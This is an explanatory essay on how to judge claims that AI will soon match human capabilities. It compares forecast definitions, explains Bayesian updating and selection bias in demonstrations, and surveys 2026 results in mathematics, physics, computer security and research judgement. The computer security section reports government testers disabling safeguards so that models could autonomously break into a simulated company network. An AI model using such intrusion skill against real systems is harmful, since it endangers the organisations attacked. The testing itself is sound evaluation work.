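# Judging whether AI could match human capabilities soon, from demonstrations and from forecasts

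## The question, and what would count as matching human capabilities

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for machines that can do what people can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that half a year earlier, the median expert on a standing panel had put a fairly similar milestone at 2050. Most people have probably read neither forecast and judge from what they have seen AI do. Someone who watches an AI system prove a hard theorem may conclude that human-level AI is near, while someone who watches one muddle a simple errand may conclude that it is decades away.

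What people have seen AI do seems to affect what they expect of it. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff work with strong systems all day, but they also chose to join an AI company and have a stake in its success, so the gap is not a clean measure of how familiarity affects expectations.

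The evidence on this question consists of impressions from watching or using current systems, and systematic forecasts from surveys, expert panels, prediction markets and mathematical models. Forecasters give a date or a probability for an event defined in advance.

Impressions are up to date and concrete, but they cover only a handful of tasks, often ones that a company or an enthusiast picked, and the observer may choose the standard for judging them only afterwards. Forecasts cover the whole question, but they go out of date quickly. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and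 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI experts necessarily have no track record in predicting this particular event.

Forecasts also can't simply overrule impressions, because impressions go into them. The AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and Halstead, runs a model that predicts, among other things, when a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. One input is how long a coding task AI must be able to complete before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut this input from three years to one because of the "impressiveness" of a single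 model, Claude Opus 4.6. The change may have been sound, but a reader who was impressed by the same model and takes the group's move to an earlier date as independent confirmation has counted one observation twice.

### Basic terms

The frontier is what the most capable existing AI systems can do, whether or not the public can use them. A demonstration is one instance, shown or experienced, of a system doing a task or failing at it. A capability is what the system can do under suitable conditions. One success proves that the system can do the task at least sometimes, but one failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the cause may be a badly worded request or a missing tool.

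A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's model o3 scored 24% on it at the end of 2024. That score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025, and forecasts made after the announcement were much higher.

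A forecast gives a probability that an event will happen by a certain date. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will happen. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

Odds express a probability as the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. They make it easy to work out how much an observation should change someone's estimate. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an accountant gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI will match people at all office work by 2030, and then watches a system draw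 up a company's accounts correctly. The accountant thinks this success had a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The estimate moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. The change is small because the success was likely either way. If the system had failed, the ratio would have been 10/40, giving odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%.

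None of this arithmetic can start until the claim is definite, and "AI will match human capabilities" is not.

### Choices that fix the target

The date when AI matches human capabilities depends partly on which tasks count and how many of them AI must be able to do. In a made-up example, AI can do 90 out of 100 human tasks by 2029, 95 by 2032, and all 100 only in 2060. Someone who holds exactly these beliefs could answer 2029, 2032 or 2060, depending on whether they require 90%, 95% or all of the tasks. The spread is wide when AI capability is "jagged", the field's term for being excellent in some areas and poor in others.

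What counts as matching human capabilities also depends on which human the AI is compared with. One definition that Sarma and colleagues list compares it with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. Others use a working professional or the best living expert. The choice matters most for specialised work. A typical adult cannot prove a research-level theorem, so a system could comfortably beat that adult at mathematics and still be no use to research mathematicians.

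Cost is easy to overlook because demonstrations seldom include it. If an hour of a professional's work costs $60, a system that does the same work for $61 fails a rule that AI must be cheaper, but even a system that does it for $300 passes a rule that allows up to five times the human cost.

Whether to count physical work is perhaps the largest choice in defining human capabilities. Leaving it out excludes cooking, nursing, wiring a house and everything else that needs a capable body, so there is no need to predict how fast robots will improve.

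Doing a whole job takes more reliability than doing a single task. If a piece of work has 20 steps, and any mistake goes uncaught and ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the work correctly 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Real work is usually more forgiving because workers notice and fix their errors, but the system then needs that skill too. An occupation also requires skills like deciding what to do next and remembering in June what one promised in March, and a list of separate tasks can miss all of these.

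Finally, the event being forecast may be the existence of a system or something that follows from it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; then products and workplaces use it; then its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. That delay is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take, because software spreads much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people mean by AI "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change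 the outcome.

### Five definitions in use

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. Respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", including physical tasks. They were to ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

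HLMI is sometimes defined more weakly. Sarma and colleagues also give a definition from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which HLMI only has to match an ordinary person's work in the majority of occupations. That is much weaker because it leaves out some occupations altogether and sets no condition on cost. At one point they use this definition when describing the results of the 2023 survey, although its respondents had answered the stricter question. Below, HLMI always means the strict version.

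The survey also asked about full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Before giving a date for it, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and thought of one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task (HLMI) should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues make this point, and call it surprising that the survey's date for an even chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The gap doesn't have to mean that any respondent was inconsistent, because different participants answered the two questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's own documentation, explains this split.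 Adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions told respondents, in the same words, to leave it aside, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced, surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most common name for human-level AI and the one with the least settled meaning. For the panel, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

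- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The comparison is with professionals as they performed in 2025, so workers who improve with AI's help do not raise the standard. The panel forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists, so the forecast is partly a prediction of the panel's own judgment. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own article also describes the target differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

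The remaining two definitions come from the AI Futures Project, which has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower ones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a SAR more exactly. Placed in a present-day AI company, it must match the research taste (the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results) of a human staff in which everyone was as good as the top researcher, while using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to do all the company's coding using 5% of the company's computing power. It need not be able to do anything outside AI research.

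Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's working test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The system has to be able to do only a tenth of those jobs at once, whichever tenth is chosen, using half the country's computing power for AI. In their newer forecast, Lifland and colleagues call the same milestone "all white-collar work". That phrase is broader, since schoolteachers and trial lawyers do white-collar work that is mostly not remote.

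| Target | What AI must do | Compared with | Limit on cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Counts |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Counts |
| The panel's AGI | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human cost | Does not count |
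| SAR | All of AI research, coding included | Top researcher at an AI company | 1% of the company's computing power, plus 5% for coding | Does not count |
| TED-AI | 95% of US remote jobs, in full | Top human experts | Half of US computing power for AI, for any tenth of the jobs | Does not count |

None of the five specifies a success rate. They leave the required reliability implicit in words like "better" and "outperform", so two judges could disagree about whether a system qualifies if it does brilliant work nine times out of ten and ruins the tenth.

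Neither the panel's AGI nor TED-AI implies the other. A system that did 90% of the tasks in every office job but always needed a person for the rest could count as AGI under the panel's definition, but not as TED-AI, which requires whole jobs. If a system completely took over nearly all remote jobs but was hopeless at one small profession, it would be TED-AI, which can miss one in twenty occupations, but it would not meet the panel's definition, because the panel requires every occupation.

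### A worked example: the theorem prover

A system could prove new theorems as well as the best mathematicians and still be unable to run a household, because it has no body to cook or clean with. It could also be unable to run a small online shop. It might handle each email and price well, but over several months order too much stock and forget what it agreed with a supplier.

A system that does laundry worse than people do is not HLMI, however good it is at mathematics, because one task that people do better is enough to rule it out. It also falls short of full automation of labour, which would have to include the work of housekeepers and shopkeepers.

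The panel's definition excludes the household tasks, leaving only the shop to judge. Managing an online shop is mainly non-physical work, so the system fails if it falls short of a very good manager on more than a tenth of the tasks. It does the individual tasks well, but whether it passes depends on whether "keep the business solvent for a year" is one task among many or the purpose of all the others. The definition does not settle this, and a panel member who had watched the system answer customers for an afternoon might well vote differently from one who had seen the accounts in December.

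An AI that failed only at shopkeeping could still count as TED-AI, because shopkeepers make up far less than 5% of remote workers. But if it failed because it loses track of commitments over several months, it will also lose track of them in project management, sales and law. Those jobs together easily exceed the 5% allowance, so the AI would not qualify.

The household and the shop have no bearing on SAR. If the system also has excellent research taste and can do all the coding, it qualifies, and an AI company could dismiss its researchers even if the system could not cook. The theorems are not sufficient evidence that a system qualifies, because proving a stated result and choosing a good experiment are different skills. People who watch SAR closely care more about what they expect to follow it than about its resemblance to a human being. Mowshowitz, for example, expects a SAR to build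 better AI, leading soon to something like TED-AI.

### Same observations, different dates

Two people can draw the same conclusions from the same demonstrations and still give different answers about human-level AI, because they define it differently. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that AI will do practically all office work at expert level by 2032, and a 15% chance that machines will do all physical work by then. The first person has TED-AI in mind and says that human-level AI will probably be here by 2032. The second has HLMI in mind, which requires both, and says it probably won't be, since the chance of both happening is at most 15%, the chance of the less likely one.

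In a single survey by Sacher and colleagues, 39% of US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then. These beliefs are compatible because AI could make one such discovery in one field without being able to do most of the tasks in a job reliably.

Conditions attached to a date have a similar effect. Respondents to the survey of researchers were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown when they predict that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027. The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

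People can disagree even when they are forecasting the same milestone. Mowshowitz considered the same one as Lifland and colleagues, a SAR in 2027, and drew on the same METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, but put the chance somewhat under 50%. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The AI Futures Project and the expert panel disagree much more, and differences in wording don't seem to explain most of the gap. The panel's AGI is harder to achieve than TED-AI in that it must be on sale and cover every office occupation, but easier in that it has to beat only a very good professional, and on only nine tasks in ten. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the panel answered in the spring and the METR report came out in the autumn. The rest is a disagreement about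 what AI can do now and how fast that is changing.

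## Finding out what the best current systems can do

People who say they have tried AI may have used very different systems. One person might have typed a question into a free chatbot last spring, while another gave this month's strongest model a computer, web access and a day to finish a task. Neither has tried the models that AI companies use only internally.

### Layers of access

The bottom layer is free products, which often run smaller or older models, or give a strong model only seconds to answer. Next are the strongest public models, which usually require a subscription or a charge per use. They can do more when they have hours to work and tools such as web search and a computer to run programs on. A model that carries out tasks with tools this way is called an agent, and the software that connects it to the tools is its harness. The top layer is models that companies have built but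 not released.

Most people's impressions probably come from the free products, although recent figures are scarce. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 7% of free ChatGPT users used a reasoning model on a given day, up from under 1%. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so the other free users were getting only quick answers that day. The share using reasoning models may well be higher now.

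People who judge AI by a slightly outdated model can badly underestimate what the best current systems can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for models to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

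The lag between internal and public models varies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of Astra had produced by August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public about a month later, in the week of Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). By October the company had another internal model, which had produced many more results, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gave no release date for it. Outsiders know about such models mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

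### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, time and attempts used to get a system's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a system look weaker than it is, and the Zero Energy runs show how much time alone can matter. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and took a median of 42.6 hours to break in. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure in at least six of the 11.

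Many products also have a setting for how much effort the model puts in. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on complete physics research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 0.97 hours on average and cost $10.35 at its top setting, compared with 0.42 hours and $2.79 at the setting below. A person who doesn't change the setting may see a model do less than half the work it could do.

The wording of a prompt can matter too, sometimes for no known reason. In one anecdotal example, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who used the AI system AlphaEvolve to look for better solutions to 67 problems, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help.

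Safeguards can hide a capability completely. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict what these models will do in cyberattacks. A member of the public who asked for the same break-in might well get a refusal, whether or not the model could do it.

### Mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on about 9% of them. By OpenAI's own breakdown, reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

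A 6% success rate means more here than it would on an exam, because mathematicians had not solved any of these problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of them on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI systems drew up that list. The effort was also small. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer product. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much thinking costs $100 to $1,000.

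OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%. Leech and colleagues point out that three hours of computing is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before. The lower rate in October could therefore reflect less computing per problem, but the problems may also have been harder, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean check is strong evidence if the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, illustrates the problem with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a programmer who writes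 "natural numbers" has written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that false statement, but it would accept a correct proof of a statement that someone had accidentally made easier than the intended theorem.

Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 October results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Some of these prove only an intermediate result, and OpenAI never said otherwise. The errors found so far were in manuscripts without Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

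The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly an accurate report of AI's limits can become outdated. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on August 10, 2026, reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a bound on how many zeros obey it. That week, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

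In October, one of OpenAI's manuscripts ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip, where nobody had previously excluded more than a sliver. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day. This was 102 days after the failed attempt.

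How much the AI did alone varies from case to case. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier version of the problem, and says that Claude supplied a key idea near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). By contrast, Dent reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The amount of human help matters for a target like HLMI, which requires unaided machines.

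In September, OpenAI had also solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls this only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Riemann hypothesis was the third of these problems to be solved.

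On December 4, OpenAI posted a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns shapes with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

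### Physics

In theoretical physics, the best AI agents now do specialist calculations about as reliably as the specialists. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. Each problem would typically take a world expert up to about a day without AI. The set is meant to represent ordinary research calculations rather than to catch models out, so they did not exclude problems that AI could solve.

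One problem concerns a black string, a relative of the black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. One of that paper's authors needed about a day. The researchers estimated that the few other experts able to do it would have needed several days.

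Chandra and colleagues gave five agents each problem with no hints, once with web search and once without, and graded the final answers.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost of the 50 problems with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

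The choice of agent makes far more difference here than whether it can search the web. GPT-6 Astra solved the black-string problem for a couple of dollars, while Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, a mistake an expert would spot at once. A physicist who tried only Gemini and GLM could reasonably conclude that AI doesn't understand the subject.

Astra's results were also better than they first appeared. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of its other answers wrong, but then checked with the experts and found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either and which depended partly on a play on the terms in the question.

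Each agent ran only once per condition, so differences of a few problems mean little. GLM did worse with web search largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that an answer had leaked.

As of October, agents working alone had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they had produced several in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because physics researchers have to find a question worth asking and turn it into something calculable before they have a calculation with a definite answer. When the first version proves too hard, a good researcher switches to an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues find that agents do this poorly, and that agents asked for new problems tend to fix on dull details.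 They use the systems daily, but say they can't quantify these impressions.

### Computer security

Zero Energy is harder than most hacking tests because nobody planted a way in, whereas AISI's earlier simulated networks each contained a deliberate weak path. AISI spent five months working on this one with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the practices that real defenders use, and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

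GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

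Real attackers face active defenders watching for intruders, but the test network had none. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test therefore supports the claim that these models can find their own way through a well-secured network, but not that they could do so while a security team was trying to stop them.

### Research judgement

Tests of whether AI has good research judgement give conflicting results, largely because they measure different things. A SAR must have research taste, which includes choosing both research directions and experiments, and a system could be good at choosing experiments but bad at choosing directions.

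*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments for a given problem. The test has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so better programming can't explain a better score. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

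Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard in its use of computing power. If an expert needed 40 hours on a chip to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead of the experts, but eight tasks are too few to measure its lead precisely. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much with the model as with an expert.

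Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can identify the better of two proposed AI safety projects. They asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

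Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs it would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing.

TasteVal shows a model the results of each experiment, so the model can correct itself, and scores it on a measured outcome. TASTE gives the model no feedback and treats the answers that experienced researchers prefer as correct. A score so close to chance on TASTE is unlikely to mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers, although a low score could in principle mean that.

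Two tests from other fields fit the same pattern. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. An original idea that no researcher had yet pursued would score poorly on this test, so it measures resemblance to human researchers as much as quality.

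On this evidence, the best systems in late 2026 perform at or above expert level when given a well-defined problem with a checkable answer. They are clearly weaker at deciding which problems are worth working on.

### Everyday tasks, paid work and physical work

Most of these results compare AI with specialists. Few people could choose well between two AI safety proposals, so a model that does it badly isn't necessarily falling short of an ordinary adult. Other tests are better suited to that comparison, though scores from early 2026 or before describe models that newer ones have since replaced:

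- **Unfamiliar situations.** In ARC-AGI-3, AI systems play simple video games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal, as human players do.
- **Single pieces of office work.** In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare AI's work with that of a human colleague on tasks from 44 occupations.
- **Whole paid projects.** In the Remote Labor Index, AI systems attempt complete freelance jobs, and judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

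A model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index, because a freelance project gives it many more chances to make a serious mistake. The Remote Labor Index is closer to what TED-AI requires, because TED-AI is defined in terms of whole jobs.

Ordinary adults most clearly outperform these systems at physical work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 act through a computer and can't make a bed or carry shopping upstairs. Robots that use similar models might be able to, but a video of one folding a shirt is weak evidence. To judge such robots, we need to know how often they succeed in homes their developers have never seen, and how often a person has to step in.

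### Bringing one's picture up to date

Anyone whose impression of AI rests on a trial, an article or a video can check it in four steps.

1. **Find the exact model.** Product names hide large differences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol are separate models, and "ChatGPT" could mean either of them or something older. Then look up the strongest public model and see whether it is the same one.
2. **Find the date of the test, which may be much earlier than the date of the article.** Quanta Magazine's account of AlphaEvolve appeared in April 2026, but the 67 problems date from before late May 2025. The system improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of them, which would be a very misleading summary of AI mathematics today.
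3. **Find the settings.** These include the tools, the time limit, the effort level, the number of attempts, any safeguards and any help from a person. If a system failed, check whether it had what a human professional would have had.
4. **Find an independent tester.** AISI and the physicists behind TheoPhysEval tested models that other organisations had built. When the only source is the developer, separate what outsiders can check from what they can't. Anyone with a large enough computer can run OpenAI's Lean proofs, but the figure of 4,000 attempted problems rests on the company's word.

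Suppose someone read in August that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and concluded that AI could not do mathematics at that level. The report was accurate, but it came from the developer and described one unreleased model in one month, after a challenge from a member of staff. It supported only the claim that this model did not manage the proof in August, which is still true. The broader conclusion about AI lasted until November 20. At the pace of 2026, a failure more than about three months old is a reason to search for a newer result before relying on it.

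## Judging what a demonstration or a trial of one's own shows

A person can know exactly which model a demonstration used, and with what settings, and still misread it, because the presenter decided what to show. Five questions uncover most of the problems:

- Who chose the task? A company will usually choose something its system does well, and a critic something it does badly. A task that the audience suggests on the spot is better evidence than either.
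- How many attempts did the presenter make? A recorded success may be the only one out of twenty.
- What help did the system get? Hints and worked examples count as help, and so does a person who steers the system away from dead ends.
- Who checked the result? A long proof or a legal brief can look right to everyone except a specialist.
- Did the answer already exist? The system may have found it on the web, remembered it from training or read it in the prompt.

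Announcements of AI results often leave several of these questions open. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and how much mathematicians helped. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its summary of the lecture, calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that readers can't tell how often the AI succeeds.

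### The arithmetic of selection

A system might be either weak, succeeding at a certain kind of task 10% of the time, or strong, succeeding 90% of the time. If it makes one attempt in front of an audience and succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being strong is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A viewer who had thought there was a 20% chance that the system was strong should now raise that to 69%.

If the presenter had run the system 20 times in private and shown only the best attempt, the viewer would see the same thing on the screen, but it would be weaker evidence. The weak system has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of failing all 20 times, so it would produce a success to show about 88% of the time. The strong system would almost certainly produce one. The ratio therefore falls to 1/0.88, or about 1.14, and the viewer's estimate should rise only from 20% to 22%.

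| Attempts, best one shown | Weak system has a success to show | Strong system has a success to show | Likelihood ratio | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 99.9% | 3.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 1.14 | 22% |

Even three attempts cut the ratio by more than half. A viewer who doesn't know how many attempts were made can average over the possibilities. If a single attempt and the best of 20 seem equally likely, the strong system would have a success to show 95% of the time and the weak one 49%, a ratio of about 1.9.

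The calculation treats the attempts as independent. If a system that fails at a task tends to fail again for the same reason, rerunning it rarely helps, so a success within 20 attempts means nearly as much as a success on the first. The presenter could still have tried 20 different tasks and shown only the one that worked, which has the same effect as choosing among attempts.

A demonstration selected from many attempts can still show that the system can do the task at all. One correct proof is enough, however many failures came before it. A low success rate can also be good enough in practice if answers are easy to check. Someone who runs the weak system 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one correct answer, and a program that recognises correct answers can pick it out. Proof-checkers such as Lean do this for mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for advice to a client or a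 plan for a shop, where a person may take longer to find the one good answer in 20 than to do the work themselves.

Judging reliability requires counting the failures. In January 2026, Tao (2026) drew attention to a project that did this for the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The project recorded the outcome of every attempt to solve open problems with leading models, and the success rate was one or two per cent. With more than 600 problems still open, that rate would yield roughly 6 to 12 solutions, mostly to the easier ones. A person who read only the announcements would have heard about the solved problems but not the hundreds of failures.

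Teams that try a whole list of problems and report the total give a much clearer picture of what AI can do. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a Google DeepMind team announced in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from 68 problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have learned the answers, and because the list is fixed, its failures are counted along with its successes.

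### A staged video

In December 2023, Google published a video of its new AI model, Gemini. A person draws, moves objects and asks questions, and Gemini appears to watch and answer in real time. The video's description said that Google had sped up the responses. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Gemini had received still images and typed text, not live video or speech. A blog post published the same day as the video described this method, and Google later confirmed it to the BBC.

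The typed text also contained a good deal of help, much of which Chen (2023), in *How it’s Made*, Google's own account, sets out.

| Scene | What the video appears to show | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini identifies the duck after a person squeezes it | A still image, and text explaining that the duck squeaks |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a ball under moving cups | The ball's starting position, a notation for recording it, two worked examples and stills of each swap |
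| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game | The rules of the game, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

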